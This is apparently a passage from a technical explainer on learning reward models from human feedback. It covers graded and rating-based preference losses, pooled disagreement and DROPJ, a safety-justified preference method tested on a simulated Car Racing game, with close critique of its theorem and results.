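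The usual test is again accuracy on held-out pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by having each model pick the one correct response out of four, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. This last category has its own scoring rule. The best of more than 100 reward models averaged 84.1 out of 100, but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

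A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance much better in best-of-N sampling than in reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when choosing among 16 responses. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues trained language models with 17 of the reward models, and those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 gave similarly good results. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they had a different base model from the language model being trained, or had been built from preferences about a different set of prompts.

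Some newer reward models drop the assumption that each option has its own score. Chen and colleagues trained a language model to read both responses together, list the differences, decide which of them matter, turn those into criteria and then choose. During reinforcement learning, the model was rewarded for a correct choice only to the extent that the differences it listed matched a reference list. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 81.1% on two benchmarks, against 79.1% for the best single-score model in the comparison. That lead is weak evidence for the approach in general, because the comparison leaves out the single-score model that scored highest in *RewardBench 2*, and the proprietary models in it date from 2024.

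*Robometer* (2026) provides a more direct test on robot videos. A model given both videos together scored 0.655 on a measure of ranking accuracy, compared with 0.325 for one trained to score each video separately with the Bradley–Terry loss. However, a purely pairwise model cannot score an option by itself, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) points out. A planner that has to rank hundreds of possible drives needs such a score. *Robometer* keeps one by also training the same network to estimate the robot's progress in each frame.

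### Ratings and graded comparisons

A person who rates clips one at a time on a five-point scale can convey up to 2.3 bits per clip, and can say that two clips are both bad. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, a method for learning from such ratings. R4 draws one clip from each rating level, ranks the clips by predicted return, and minimises the average squared difference between rank and rating.

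Suppose the owner rates clip A as 0 (bad), clip C as 1 (neutral) and clip B as 2 (good). Under the "speed only" weights, the ranks are 2 for A, 0 for C and 1 for B, so the loss is

((2 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² + (1 − 2)²) ÷ 3 = 2.

With a tile weight of 0.5 and a grass penalty of 1.5, the returns become 1 for A, 2 for C and 3 for B. The ranks now match the ratings and the loss is zero. Whole-number ranks change only when two clips swap places, so they give no gradient in between. R4 therefore uses a smooth approximation. For example, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 receive ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2.

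R4 lets clips with the same rating have different returns, whereas an earlier rating method pulls their returns towards one value. But R4's loss depends only on rank, so any reward that puts the rating levels in the right order fits perfectly. R4 therefore does not use the information that a clip was bad in absolute terms, and learning this was one of the reasons for asking for ratings.

R4 learned faster than three preference-based methods and the earlier rating method in three of six simulated tasks, and reached higher final returns in four. Every method received the same number of labels, so the preference-based methods had the benefit of twice as many clips. However, the ratings came from the true reward and contained no mistakes. Kharyal and colleagues also ran a study with eight people, who chose to use between 4 and 12 rating levels and often gave different ratings to clips with similar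 true returns. R4 still beat the earlier rating method, but the study did not collect preferences, so it does not show whether ratings or preferences work better with people.

Other evidence favours comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Even with simulated feedback, fitting comparisons worked much better than fitting exact scores in the robotics tasks, though neither was consistently better in the Atari games. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes that people often don't know how to put a number on quality, and instead asks them how much they would pay.

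In a graded comparison, the person says which option is better and by how much. Many language-model projects collect answers such as "slightly better", but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that these are often reduced to a plain choice before training. One way to keep the grade is to set the label μ between 0.5 and 1. With μ at 1, the gradient P − μ never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two returns apart, whereas with μ at 0.75 it reaches zero when the returns differ by 1.1, so the label determines the size of the gap. A graded label can also come from the reason a person gives.

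Somebody still has to decide that "slightly better" means 0.75. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn this from the data. Their model divides the range of possible return differences into seven intervals, from "much worse" to "much better", and fits the boundaries together with the reward. The probability of a label is

P(label) = σ(upper boundary − d) − σ(lower boundary − d),

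where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)).

In one test, this method made 282 ranking errors, 35% fewer than the 433 made with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The errors were also smaller, with the wrong response scoring higher by an average of 0.5 instead of 3.8. This may be partly because the method penalises large boundaries, which tends to keep all score differences small. On 448 new pairs, the method predicted the strength of the preference to within one level 72.5% of the time.

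The advantage over simpler ways of using the grades is less clear. Across twelve combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark, the best version of the method had the highest average in seven, and older rules with hand-picked numbers had the highest in four. *ResponseRank* (2025) tries to avoid the extra question by inferring preference strength from signals such as how long each person takes to answer.

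### Inconsistent answers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model: preferences never form a cycle, one number captures quality, only the difference in that number matters, and the answer doesn't depend on who gives it. People often violate these assumptions. If an owner prefers clip A to clip B, B to C, and C to A, no reward fits all three answers, and the loss is lowest when the three clips have equal returns.

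Random mistakes mostly raise the number of labels needed. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which replaces P with 0.9 × P + 0.05. Every answer then has a probability of at least 0.05, which limits how much a single mistake can add to the loss. In the driving example, "B over A" would raise the belief in "careful" to 0.71 instead of 0.73. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of their graded labels with random ones and saw no loss of accuracy. Their model still learned something useful when half the labels were random.

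Mistakes that people share are more serious, because collecting more answers only reinforces them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the examples of labellers preferring a longer response because it looks more helpful, or rewarding confidence in a wrong answer. Results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether style sways reward models, suggest that the models do learn such biases. The four single-score models that Chen and colleagues list scored 83% to 90% on the original RewardBench, but only 53% to 68% on RM-Bench, though some of that drop reflects subtler differences in content.

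### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The regret objection concerns what people look at when they choose. In the grid-world study by Knox and colleagues, 50 people gave 1,812 preferences. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for return and 0.69 for guessing. With about 180 or more answers, both assumptions always led to near-optimal behaviour, while with fewer answers regret succeeded more often. But the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the results for return, and without that batch return did worse than acting at random.

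If people do judge by regret, a model that assumes they judge by return learns the optimal advantage instead of a reward. The optimal advantage is how much worse each action is than the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is about this mistake. An action's advantage depends on the layout of the track as well as on what the owner wants, so the learned advantage may be wrong when the track changes.

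Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to answer in the way an algorithm assumes, instead of changing the algorithm. They taught people to compare clips by either return or regret, and both groups' choices moved towards the rule they had learned. When people then judged clips from an unfamiliar game, only the training in return still had an effect, possibly because regret is tiring to work out. Closer agreement with the rule did not guarantee a better reward, since rewards learned from the return-trained group did comparatively poorly in the original game. Whether preferences are assumed to follow return or regret matters most for tasks with many steps. The difference largely disappears for a language model that gives a single response.

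### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose two people share the car, one who cares only about speed and one who is careful, and a program pools equal numbers of answers from each. Clip B beats clip A 27% of the time for the first owner and 73% for the second, or 50% overall. A reward model fitted to this pooled comparison rates the two clips equally, though neither owner does. The model cannot fit all the pooled answers exactly, because the comparisons with clip C put B ahead of C by a reward of 1 and A ahead of C by 0.8, which implies that B is better than A.

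*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for trading one person's interests against another's that nobody openly chose. It adds that pooling can break basic principles for combining rankings and reward strategic answers. If the careful owner always chose clip B over clip A, instead of 73% of the time, the pooled model would put B ahead by 0.55.

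*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) instead fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers. This preserves the disagreement but gives each model fewer answers to learn from. It also doesn't settle which owner's reward the car should follow when both are on board.

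## Turning a stated reason into a graded preference label

An owner who prefers clip B to clip A "because A went onto the grass" has given both a choice and a reason. The simplest way to use the reason is to base the strength of the preference label on it. A choice made for safety gets a label at or near 1, while a choice made for an ordinary reason, such as distance covered, gets a label closer to 0.5. The loss function and the reward model stay the same. Kazantzidis and his co-authors first used this idea to train a policy directly and later to train a reward model.

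### From training a policy to training a reward model

The method grew out of work on agents that have to learn without dangerous trial and error. In 2019, Frye and Feige, in *Parenting*, tested one such agent on a small simulated island, where it had to reach a goal without stepping into the water. In unfamiliar surroundings the agent pauses and proposes two actions. The person picks one, says that either will do, or rejects both as too dangerous. The policy itself learns to predict these choices. If π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, the predicted chance that the person prefers a to b is

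π(a) ÷ (π(a) + π(b)).

Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before, with labels of 1, 0.5 and 0. Frye and Feige avoided a reward model partly because an agent optimising one would keep trying dangerous actions. In their tests, which used a program in place of the person, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent drowned about 2,300 times on average before it learned the best route. An agent using the most cautious version of their method drowned 0.6 times on average.

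*How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022) adds reasons to this scheme in a method called JPAL-HA (Justified Human Preferences for Active Learning with Hypothetical Actions). Along with a preference, the person says whether at least one of the two actions would be fatal. The preferred action gets a label of 1 if so and 0.75 otherwise.

The loss is lowest when the fraction above equals the label. A label of 0.75 therefore makes the preferred action three times as likely as the other, while a label of 1 pushes the other action's probability towards zero. Without reasons, every clear preference has a label of 1, so training pushes the probability of a rejected route towards zero whether the route is slow or fatal.

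After a warning, the agent asks follow-up questions about "hypothetical actions", which are other moves it could make from the same position. It usually asks only whether each move would be safe. The answers let it learn where the dangers are without moving, and it may find a better action than the two it first proposed.

The table gives averages from 1,000 simulated runs per method on a modified version of the island, with *Parenting* as the baseline.

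| Method | Deaths during training | Questions before acting | Steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.07 | 26.3 | 37.7 |
| With justifications | 0.04 | 31.1 | 41.9 |
| With justifications and hypothetical actions | 0.02 | 25.9 | 37.8 |

The full method had significantly fewer deaths than the baseline. The effect of justifications alone is harder to judge, because the version that added only justifications also asked nearly five more questions per run, and extra questions can prevent deaths on their own. Adding hypothetical actions brought the number of questions back down, but the paper does not list follow-up questions separately, so the total effort may be higher than this number suggests. A less cautious setting of the full method asked about two fewer questions per run but raised the average to 0.13 deaths.

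Eight people then used a keyboard to train a small mobile robot on a physical copy of the board. They took 5 minutes 4 seconds on average, and 3 minutes 45 seconds when they repeated the task on a computer without the robot. The fastest computer run averaged 5.9 seconds per question. People can therefore answer at a practical speed, but this test measured time and had no comparison group without justifications. The evidence that giving reasons prevented deaths comes only from simulation on one small board.

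JPAL-HA also avoids a reward model, for the same reason as Frye and Feige. The same team's 2026 driving method, DROPJ (Dream-World Reward Learning from One-Shot Human Preferences and Justifications), does use one, because the user's practice drives and the planner's trials both take place in a learned simulator, where driving onto grass does no harm.

Frye and Feige also objected that preferences between equally long clips do not determine a constant added to every step's reward, which matters when routes differ in length. DROPJ's planner compares candidate drives of the same length, so the constant cannot change which one it chooses.

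### How DROPJ assigns labels

When there is only one safety concern, such as grass, the user first says whether each clip is safe. The program asks which clip is better only if both are safe. Kazantzidis and colleagues convert the answers into labels as follows, using their standard weights of 1 for a safety reason and 0.75 for any other reason.

| First clip safe? | Second clip safe? | Preferred clip | Label |
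|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not asked | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | First | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes | Equal | 0.5 |
| No | No | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Second | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | Not asked | 0 |

"B over A" therefore gets a label of 1, because clip A goes onto the grass, and "B over C" gets 0.75.

The procedure can override the owner's trade-offs. Under the "careful" weights, clips A and C have the same return, because A's extra tiles make up for its two steps on grass. But once the owner marks A as unsafe, the procedure assigns a label of 1 in favor of C, without letting the owner call the clips equal.

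But two unsafe clips always count as equal, however much they differ in severity. A clip where the car touches the grass for one step ties with a clip where it stays on the grass throughout. The resulting label of 0.5 trains the model to give the two clips equal returns, which works against learning that more time on the grass is worse.

Some pairs fit none of the answers. If one car is returning to the road while the other is leaving it, the researchers' rule is to skip the question, because both cars are unsafe but calling them equal could mislead the model. As a result, the training data don't directly compare recovering from a mistake with making one.

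Genuine ties between safe clips are still worth keeping. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) points out that discarding ties wastes labelled pairs, and that merging "slightly better" with "better" loses information.

DROPJ extends the rule to several safety concerns. On a harder track with potholes and other cars, each reason has its own weight, above 0.5 and at most 1. The user names the most severe problem in either clip and then says which clip is better. If that reason has weight w, the label is

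- w if the first clip is better,
- 0.5 if the clips are equal,
- 1 − w if the second clip is better.

Suppose the car in the first clip hits both a pothole and another car, while the car in the second commits no violations. The user answers "car" and "second", and the label is 1 minus the weight for cars. The pothole does not affect the label. This keeps the questions short, but it treats a clip with three violations like a clip with only the worst of them. A user can still prefer one unsafe clip to another, such as driving on grass to a collision.

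The answer screen preselects the default reason to save a click, so a user who forgets to change it can record a safety answer as an ordinary one.

### The return difference behind each label

As with plain preferences, the loss for a pair is lowest when P, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, equals the label μ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this happens when the return difference is

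d = ln(μ ÷ (1 − μ)).

Each label thus has a target difference in return, and a lowest possible loss.

| Label | Target return difference | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.10 |
| 1 | No finite value | 0 |

With a label of 1, the final gap depends on when training stops and how strongly the engineer penalises large weights. Equal changes in the label also have very different effects on the target gap. Raising the label from 0.75 to 0.77 moves the target from 1.10 to 1.21, while raising it from 0.98 to 1 removes the limit.

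Giving ordinary reasons a lower label limits the damage from careless answers. If the user picks the wrong one of two safe clips, the target becomes −1.10 instead of 1.10. With plain preferences, the same mistake gives a label of 0, which has no finite target. DROPJ has no such protection when the user marks the wrong clip as unsafe.

The last column matters when judging a model by its training loss. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) notes that the loss cannot fall below the average entropy of the labels, which measures their uncertainty. A model that fits every 0.75 label perfectly still has a loss of 0.56 on those pairs. Even a loss well above the minimum can be acceptable. In the driving game Enduro, the loss was more than four times the minimum, yet the learned reward correlated highly with the true one because the model had learned to recognise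 important events, such as crashes, while ignoring small differences between similar clips.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as an estimate of how often people prefer one option, so 0.7 might mean that 70% of raters chose it. DROPJ's labels are not probabilities in this sense. An owner who would choose clip B over clip C every time still produces a label of 0.75. A model that fits this label wrongly predicts that the owner would choose C one time in four, though its rankings remain usable.

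Afsharrad and colleagues raise a related objection to hand-set labels for language models. One such scheme labels four strengths of preference 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. These labels correspond to return differences of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, but the scheme gives no reason why people's grades should correspond to those gaps. The same is true of DROPJ's weights, which the researchers chose by judgement and then varied in experiments.

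We can now fit the driving example by hand, using 0.95 instead of 1 for safety so that the answer is finite. Clip B covers two more tiles than clip C, and neither touches the grass. A label of 0.75 for "B over C" therefore requires

2 × tile weight = 1.10,

so the tile weight is 0.55. Clip B covers two fewer tiles than clip A and spends two fewer steps on grass. A label of 0.95 for "B over A" requires

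2 × grass penalty − 2 × tile weight = 2.94,

so the grass penalty is 2.02. One step on grass now costs as much as 2.02 ÷ 0.55, or about 3.7 tiles. With 0.95 for both answers, the tile weight is 1.47 and the grass penalty is 2.94, so a step on grass costs only 2 tiles. The owner made the same two choices in both cases. Only the lower label for the ordinary reason made grass relatively more expensive.

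For these clips, the penalty for a grass step, measured in tiles, is always 1 plus the ratio of the two target differences. Any two equal labels therefore give a penalty of 2 tiles, whether both are 0.75 or both are 0.95. Real training follows this rule less exactly, and in the driving study the overall level of the labels mattered as well as their ratio.

### Does a safety label put safety first?

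A theorem offered in support of DROPJ states that reward models trained with safety justifications prioritise safe behaviour over other objectives. The proof assumes that the safety label is higher than the default label and that both are above 0.5. It then compares the size of the gradient, |P − μ|, for the two labels, where P is the model's predicted preference and μ is the label. When the model is undecided (P = 0.5), a safety label of 1 gives a gradient of 0.5 and a default label of 0.75 gives 0.25, so training pushes the model more strongly towards the safety answer.

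Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues presented this as a general result in their conference paper, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*. The extended version limits the gradient claim to cases "around uncertain predictions". This limit is necessary because at P = 0.9, a label of 1 gives a gradient of only 0.10, while a label of 0.75 gives 0.15. The ordinary answer, labelled 0.75, then has the stronger effect, and it pushes the two returns closer together. The two labels give gradients of equal size at P = 0.875, halfway between them.

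Gradient sizes also measure only how strongly each answer affects the next update, while the final reward depends on where all the gradients balance. The target differences are a better argument, because a safety answer has a larger target than an ordinary one. If the model can meet both targets, as in the driving example, the reward for grass falls relative to tiles.

Even then, a safety label increases the penalty for a violation without ruling it out. If each step on grass carries a penalty equal to 3.7 tiles, a shortcut that takes one step on grass and gains four tiles still has the higher return.

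The theorem can also fail outright if the clips are badly chosen. Suppose we replace clip A with clip D, in which the car covers no tiles and spends two steps on grass. The owner prefers B to D for safety, with a label of 0.95, and B to C for distance, with a label of 0.75. The tile weight is still 0.55. The car covers six more tiles in B than in D, which alone creates a return difference of 3.30, above the target of 2.94. To fit both labels exactly, the grass penalty has to be −0.18, so the learned reward gives a small bonus for unsafe driving on grass even though both labels meet the theorem's conditions.

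A safety label of 1 prevents this failure because it never penalizes a reward gap for being too large. It also helps to include clips in which unsafe driving gains something, such as a fast cut across a corner, so that tiles alone cannot explain the owner's choice. One-shot collection lets the user produce such clips deliberately.

Some of DROPJ's settings don't meet the theorem's assumptions. On the track with potholes and other cars, the researchers often kept the default weight at 1, because ordinary preferences there already counted against cars heading for an obstacle. In one setting, grass also had a weight of 1, while potholes and cars had 0.98. A collision therefore produced a slightly weaker label than an ordinary preference for distance, whereas the theorem assumes it produces a stronger one.

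The proof compares the effect of safety labels to importance weighting, in which some answers count for more during training. Literal importance weighting would keep every label at 1 and multiply the loss for safety answers. Afsharrad and colleagues describe how HelpSteer2, a language-model project, multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1 depending on the strength of preference. With a factor of 3, the gradient for a safety answer would be three times that for an ordinary answer at every value of P, so the proof's comparison would always hold. But no answer would have a finite target, and the size of every gap would depend on when training stopped.

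### What happens to the reason

Once DROPJ has calculated a label, it stores only the two clips and that number for training the reward model. The owner's reason affects how strongly the model separates the clips, but the training data doesn't identify which part of a clip the reason refers to.

Suppose the model starts with the "speed only" weights, (0.5, 0), and the owner prefers clip B to clip A because of the grass. With a label of 0.95 and a step size of 0.1, the tile weight falls from 0.50 to 0.36 and the grass penalty rises from 0 to 0.14. With a plain label of 1 and no reason, the new values were 0.35 and 0.15. Although the owner named grass as the problem, the update still changes the tile weight as much as the grass penalty. Only other comparisons, such as "B over C", can correct this.

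This is also why the model never learns to name a reason. It can give a new drive a low score, but the score doesn't show whether grass, a pothole or slow driving was responsible. To find out, a user has to compare scores on clips that differ in only one respect, or use a model that also learns to predict the reason.

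## A driving experiment with one-shot trajectories, preferences and reasons

Kazantzidis and colleagues used DROPJ to teach a simulated car to drive in Car Racing, a video game that shows a random track from above. They didn't give the car a reward function. They treated the game as the real world and their recordings of it as real driving data. They used the game's scoring, 10 points for each new tile and −1 for each step on grass or kerb, only to evaluate the finished agents.

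They reported each agent's return under that scoring and its grass rate, the share of an episode's 1,000 steps spent on grass or kerb. One new tile offsets ten steps on grass, so the return mostly reflects how far the car got. For comparison, an agent that learned from the true scores through ordinary reinforcement learning reached a return of about 2,800 but spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass during training.

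### The four steps

The researchers first built a world model. They drove 600 episodes with the keyboard, mostly safely but with some unsafe driving to stand in for past accidents. They based the model on a design that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber had tried on the same game in *World Models* (2018). An encoder compresses each image into 32 numbers, and a decoder can turn those numbers back into an image. After each action, a recurrent network updates a memory of the drive, and another network uses that memory to predict the next 32 numbers. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input lets the model simulate driving without the game. Training took about 10 hours on one graphics processor.

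Next, a user drove inside this simulator with the arrow keys while the decoder drew each predicted state on the screen. All the clips for labelling came from ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, which included deliberate driving on grass.

In the third step, the program drew random pairs of 20-step clips from the session. For each pair, the user answered DROPJ's questions about safety and preference or skipped it, for example if the simulator had glitched. Kazantzidis and colleagues then fitted the reward model, a set of three small neural networks, to the resulting labels with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

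Finally, the car drove in the original game by planning ahead. Every four steps, the planner simulated 15 candidate plans, such as braking, going straight, or turning and then going straight. In one example from the conference paper by Kazantzidis and colleagues, steering hard right for one step and then going straight had the highest predicted return, 0.80, compared with 0.63 for going straight throughout and −1.54 for holding the wheel hard right.

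A short list of sensible plans also protects the car from some errors in the models. The survey *World Models* (2026) warns that prediction errors grow quickly outside the recorded data, and that an optimiser may find behaviour that earns a high reward only because the simulator is wrong. With only 15 simple plans to choose from, the planner has little opportunity to exploit such errors. Good driving in this study therefore doesn't show that the reward model would still produce good driving with a more powerful search.

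The GitHub repository *DROPJ* by ilkaza provides the code and labelling interface, and links to the recordings and trained models, so other researchers can repeat the study with their own answers.

### Finding clips by optimisation

The main baseline, ReQueST, leaves the choice of clips to an algorithm. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, designed it to search a world model for the clip that maximises

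J(clip) + λ × log p(clip),

where J measures how useful a label for the clip would be, p is the clip's probability under the world model, and λ sets how realistic the clip must be. ReQueST runs a separate search for each of four versions of J:

- disagreement between several reward models, to find clips whose labels would change them;
- high predicted reward, to expose bad behaviour that the reward model overrates;
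- low predicted reward, to find unsafe behaviour;
- novelty, to find clips unlike those already labelled.

The user labels every step of the new clips as good, unsafe or neutral. The program retrains the reward models and searches again, so the user has to wait between rounds.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on Car Racing with simulated users and three training runs. Clips from ReQueST led to better driving than clips of random actions from the same simulator. Removing the search for low predicted reward reduced performance the most, because unsafe states are rare without a deliberate search. A person can provide examples of unsafe states without a search by driving onto the grass on purpose.

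### Five minutes of driving against hours of computation

To isolate the effect of one-shot collection, Kazantzidis and colleagues compared ReQueST with DROS, a version of their method that uses the same step-by-step labels but takes its clips from the user's driving. ReQueST took 3 minutes 14 seconds to compute each 50-step clip. Its best model, judged on return and grass rate together, used 75 clips and required about 242 minutes of waiting. The model with the highest return used 45 clips and required about 145 minutes, whereas DROS required five minutes of driving from the user.

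DROS had a higher average return at every number of labels tested, but the difference in return between the best models was uncertain (p = 0.06 in a one-sided test), and their grass rates did not differ. The conference paper had described the difference in return as significant.

Each p-value in the study comes from ten test drives per method, with one trained model per method driving all ten. The significance test can show that two trained models drive differently on random tracks, but not that the gap would be the same with another play session or set of answers. The researchers also picked each method's best model by its measured return and grass rate, which tends to make every method look better than it is.

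When testing ReQueST with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) accounted for some of this variation by training three reward models on the same feedback and running each for 500 episodes. Their experiment also suggests that human driving might produce better clips because a person who knows the task can deliberately produce the important moments. The agent's task was to collect apples in a three-dimensional game, but it collected one in only about 10 of the first 500 clips, which used random actions. With simple good, unsafe and neutral labels, the resulting agent collected barely one apple per episode.

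Kazantzidis and colleagues checked whether the user's clips were more varied than ReQueST's. They represented each state as a list of numbers and calculated a determinant over short runs of consecutive states. The determinant is close to zero when the states are nearly alike. The average total per clip was 25.64 for DROS and 14.38 for ReQueST. This score measures variety within a clip, so a set of identical clips could still score highly. A two-dimensional map of the states is better evidence of variety across the set. The user's states covered most of the map, while ReQueST's formed tighter clusters, including a few in areas the user had missed. The researchers suggest starting with one-shot collection and adding a round or two of optimisation to fill such gaps, but they did not test this.

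The time saving also depends on the baseline. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) takes its clips from a planner that improves its candidate plans over several rounds. The program saves some plans from every round, then asks about the pairs whose answers should be most informative. Liu and colleagues say generating these clips requires no extra computation, since the planner produces them anyway. Kazantzidis and colleagues argue that this approach adds significant overhead, but they did not run it. The saving of several hours is therefore only relative to ReQueST's gradient-based search.

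Robotics researchers have also begun to have people control robots in learned simulators, usually to record demonstrations for imitation. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), an operator controls a simulated robot with a keyboard or a simple hand-held device. *HapticWorld* (2026) adds force feedback. Its operators first move the real robot without a set task to provide training data for the simulator, then perform complete tasks inside it. Such recordings do not yet replace real ones. In *RynnWorld-Latent* (2026), policies trained only on simulator recordings had some success on all four real tasks, but did worse on each than policies trained only on real demonstrations.

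### Preferences against step-by-step labels

The next comparison also used one-shot collection but varied the feedback. The table shows how long the user spent answering before each method reached its best model.

| Method | Source of clips | Feedback | Seconds per answer | Answers | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Optimiser | Step labels | 1.66 | 3,675 | 102 |
| DROS | User | Step labels | 1.66 | 2,205 | 61 |
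| DROP | User | Preferences, no ties | 7.09 | 500 | 59 |
| DROPe | User | Preferences with ties | 7.36 | 500 | 62 |
| DROPJ | User | Preferences with reasons | 7.88 | 500 | 66 |

In 20 minutes, a user can give about 720 step labels or 160 preferences, so Kazantzidis and colleagues plotted performance against minutes of feedback instead of the number of answers. From 20 minutes on, all three preference methods had considerably higher returns than DROS for the same feedback time. In some test drives, DROPe almost matched the agent that had learned from the true scores.

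However, besides using a different type of feedback, the step-label methods used longer clips and planned 25 steps ahead instead of 15, since each approach worked best with its own setting. Step labels were also a poor fit for this simulator. The tiles were barely visible in its images, so the user had to guess whether the car had reached a new one from clues such as how hard it was accelerating. The fixed values for good, unsafe and neutral steps (10, −1 and 0) also let one new tile outweigh several steps on grass.

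Plain preferences did not clearly reduce driving on grass. After 40 minutes of feedback, only DROPJ stood out from the other methods on that measure.

### What the reasons added

Comparing DROPe with DROPJ best isolates the effect of giving reasons, because both allow ties. Giving reasons added about half a second per answer, or a little over four minutes for 500 pairs. DROPJ had a significantly lower grass rate (p = 0.02) but a significantly lower return (p = 0.006). The researchers saw its car slow down for bends, where the other cars often kept going and briefly ran onto the grass or spun out.

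The conference paper reports an average return of 2,097 and a grass rate of 0% for DROPJ's standard weights, compared with 2,423 and 6.3% for weights equivalent to DROPe. Under the game's scoring, this means DROPJ covered about 210 new tiles per episode, compared with 249 for plain preferences, but took 63 fewer steps on grass. Reasons therefore improved the driving only for an owner who considers a step on grass worse than losing about 0.6 of a tile. The "careful" owner from the earlier example, who would give up two tiles to avoid one step on grass, would prefer DROPJ's car, while the "speed only" owner would prefer the other.

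DROPJ combines preference and safety in a single number. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) collects similar answers (a preference between two clips and a safe or unsafe label for each) but keeps them separate and trains a policy without a reward model. Kazantzidis and colleagues did not compare DROPJ with such a method, so their results don't show whether a graded label is the best way to use the safety answers.

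### Changing the weights

Kazantzidis and colleagues repeated the training with 16 combinations of weights for safety reasons and ordinary reasons. Each cell shows the average return, then the grass rate.

| Ordinary weight | Safety 0.6 | Safety 0.75 | Safety 0.9 | Safety 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 446; 47.5% | 1,082; 21.4% | 1,272; 13.1% | 1,986; 0.2% |
| 0.75 | −235; 50.9% | 1,014; 19.2% | 1,332; 11.7% | 2,097; 0.0% |
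| 0.9 | −365; 56.7% | −173; 53.6% | 1,095; 21.7% | 2,034; 1.1% |
| 1 | −658; 76.5% | −689; 78.8% | 547; 19.2% | 2,423; 6.3% |

Giving safety less weight than ordinary reasons produced very poor driving. A safety weight of 1 worked well with every weight on ordinary reasons, and lowering the weight on ordinary reasons from 1 to 0.75 removed the remaining steps on grass.

The researchers conclude that the safety gains come strictly from the justifications, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. Three combinations give safety a higher weight than ordinary reasons but keep it below 1, and all three had lower returns and more driving on grass than plain preferences (the bottom-right cell). These combinations meet the conditions of the theorem that safety labels prioritise safe behaviour, so a higher weight for safety is not enough by itself to produce these gains. This may be because a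 safety label below 1 sets a finite target, which the reward model can sometimes meet through differences in distance without learning much about grass.

The overall level of the weights also matters. When the two weights are equal, the reason has no effect on the label, yet the grass rate was 47.5% with both at 0.6 and 6.3% with both at 1. Each cell comes from only one trained model, so small differences between neighbouring cells may be noise.

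### Potholes and other cars

A harder version of the game added potholes, which slow the car abruptly, and other cars driven by a simple program. This version required much more data. The researchers recorded 800 episodes, trained the world model for 42 hours and drove 60 episodes inside it. With both kinds of obstacle, they asked about 1,500 pairs at an average of 9.07 seconds each, or nearly four hours in total. Some of the extra pairs replaced ones the user had to skip because the larger simulator produced more glitches.

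When the road had potholes but no other cars, lowering the ordinary weight from 1 to 0.75 made the driving safer and also raised the return, because the car got stuck in potholes less often. Adjusting the safety weights then changed which hazard the car avoided more. With a weight of 0.95 on potholes and 1 on grass, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. With the two weights swapped, it kept well clear of potholes, even if that meant driving on the grass.

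With other cars present, a lower ordinary weight was no longer clearly better. Setting all four weights to 1 makes the reasons irrelevant to the labels, yet this model did about as well overall as the one with an ordinary weight of 0.75, with both returns slightly below 2,000. The lower weight led to fewer collisions with cars but more contact with grass and potholes.

Small changes to the safety weights still had visible effects. With the grass weight at 0.98 and the others at 1, the car hit very few potholes and no other cars, but spent more time on the grass. With the pothole and car weights at 0.98 instead, it almost never touched the grass but hit more potholes and cars.

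The hazards also affected one another. Lowering only the weight for cars to 0.98 increased collisions, as expected, but it also slightly increased pothole hits, because collisions often pushed the car into a nearby pothole. Kazantzidis and colleagues call this a carry-over effect. Lowering the weight for potholes also led to collisions, because the car slowed down in potholes more often and other cars ran into it. A designer therefore can't adjust one weight and expect to change only one kind of accident. The evidence for all these effects is weaker than for the main comparison, because the researchers reported no significance tests for the obstacle version.

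### How much the method depends on its recordings

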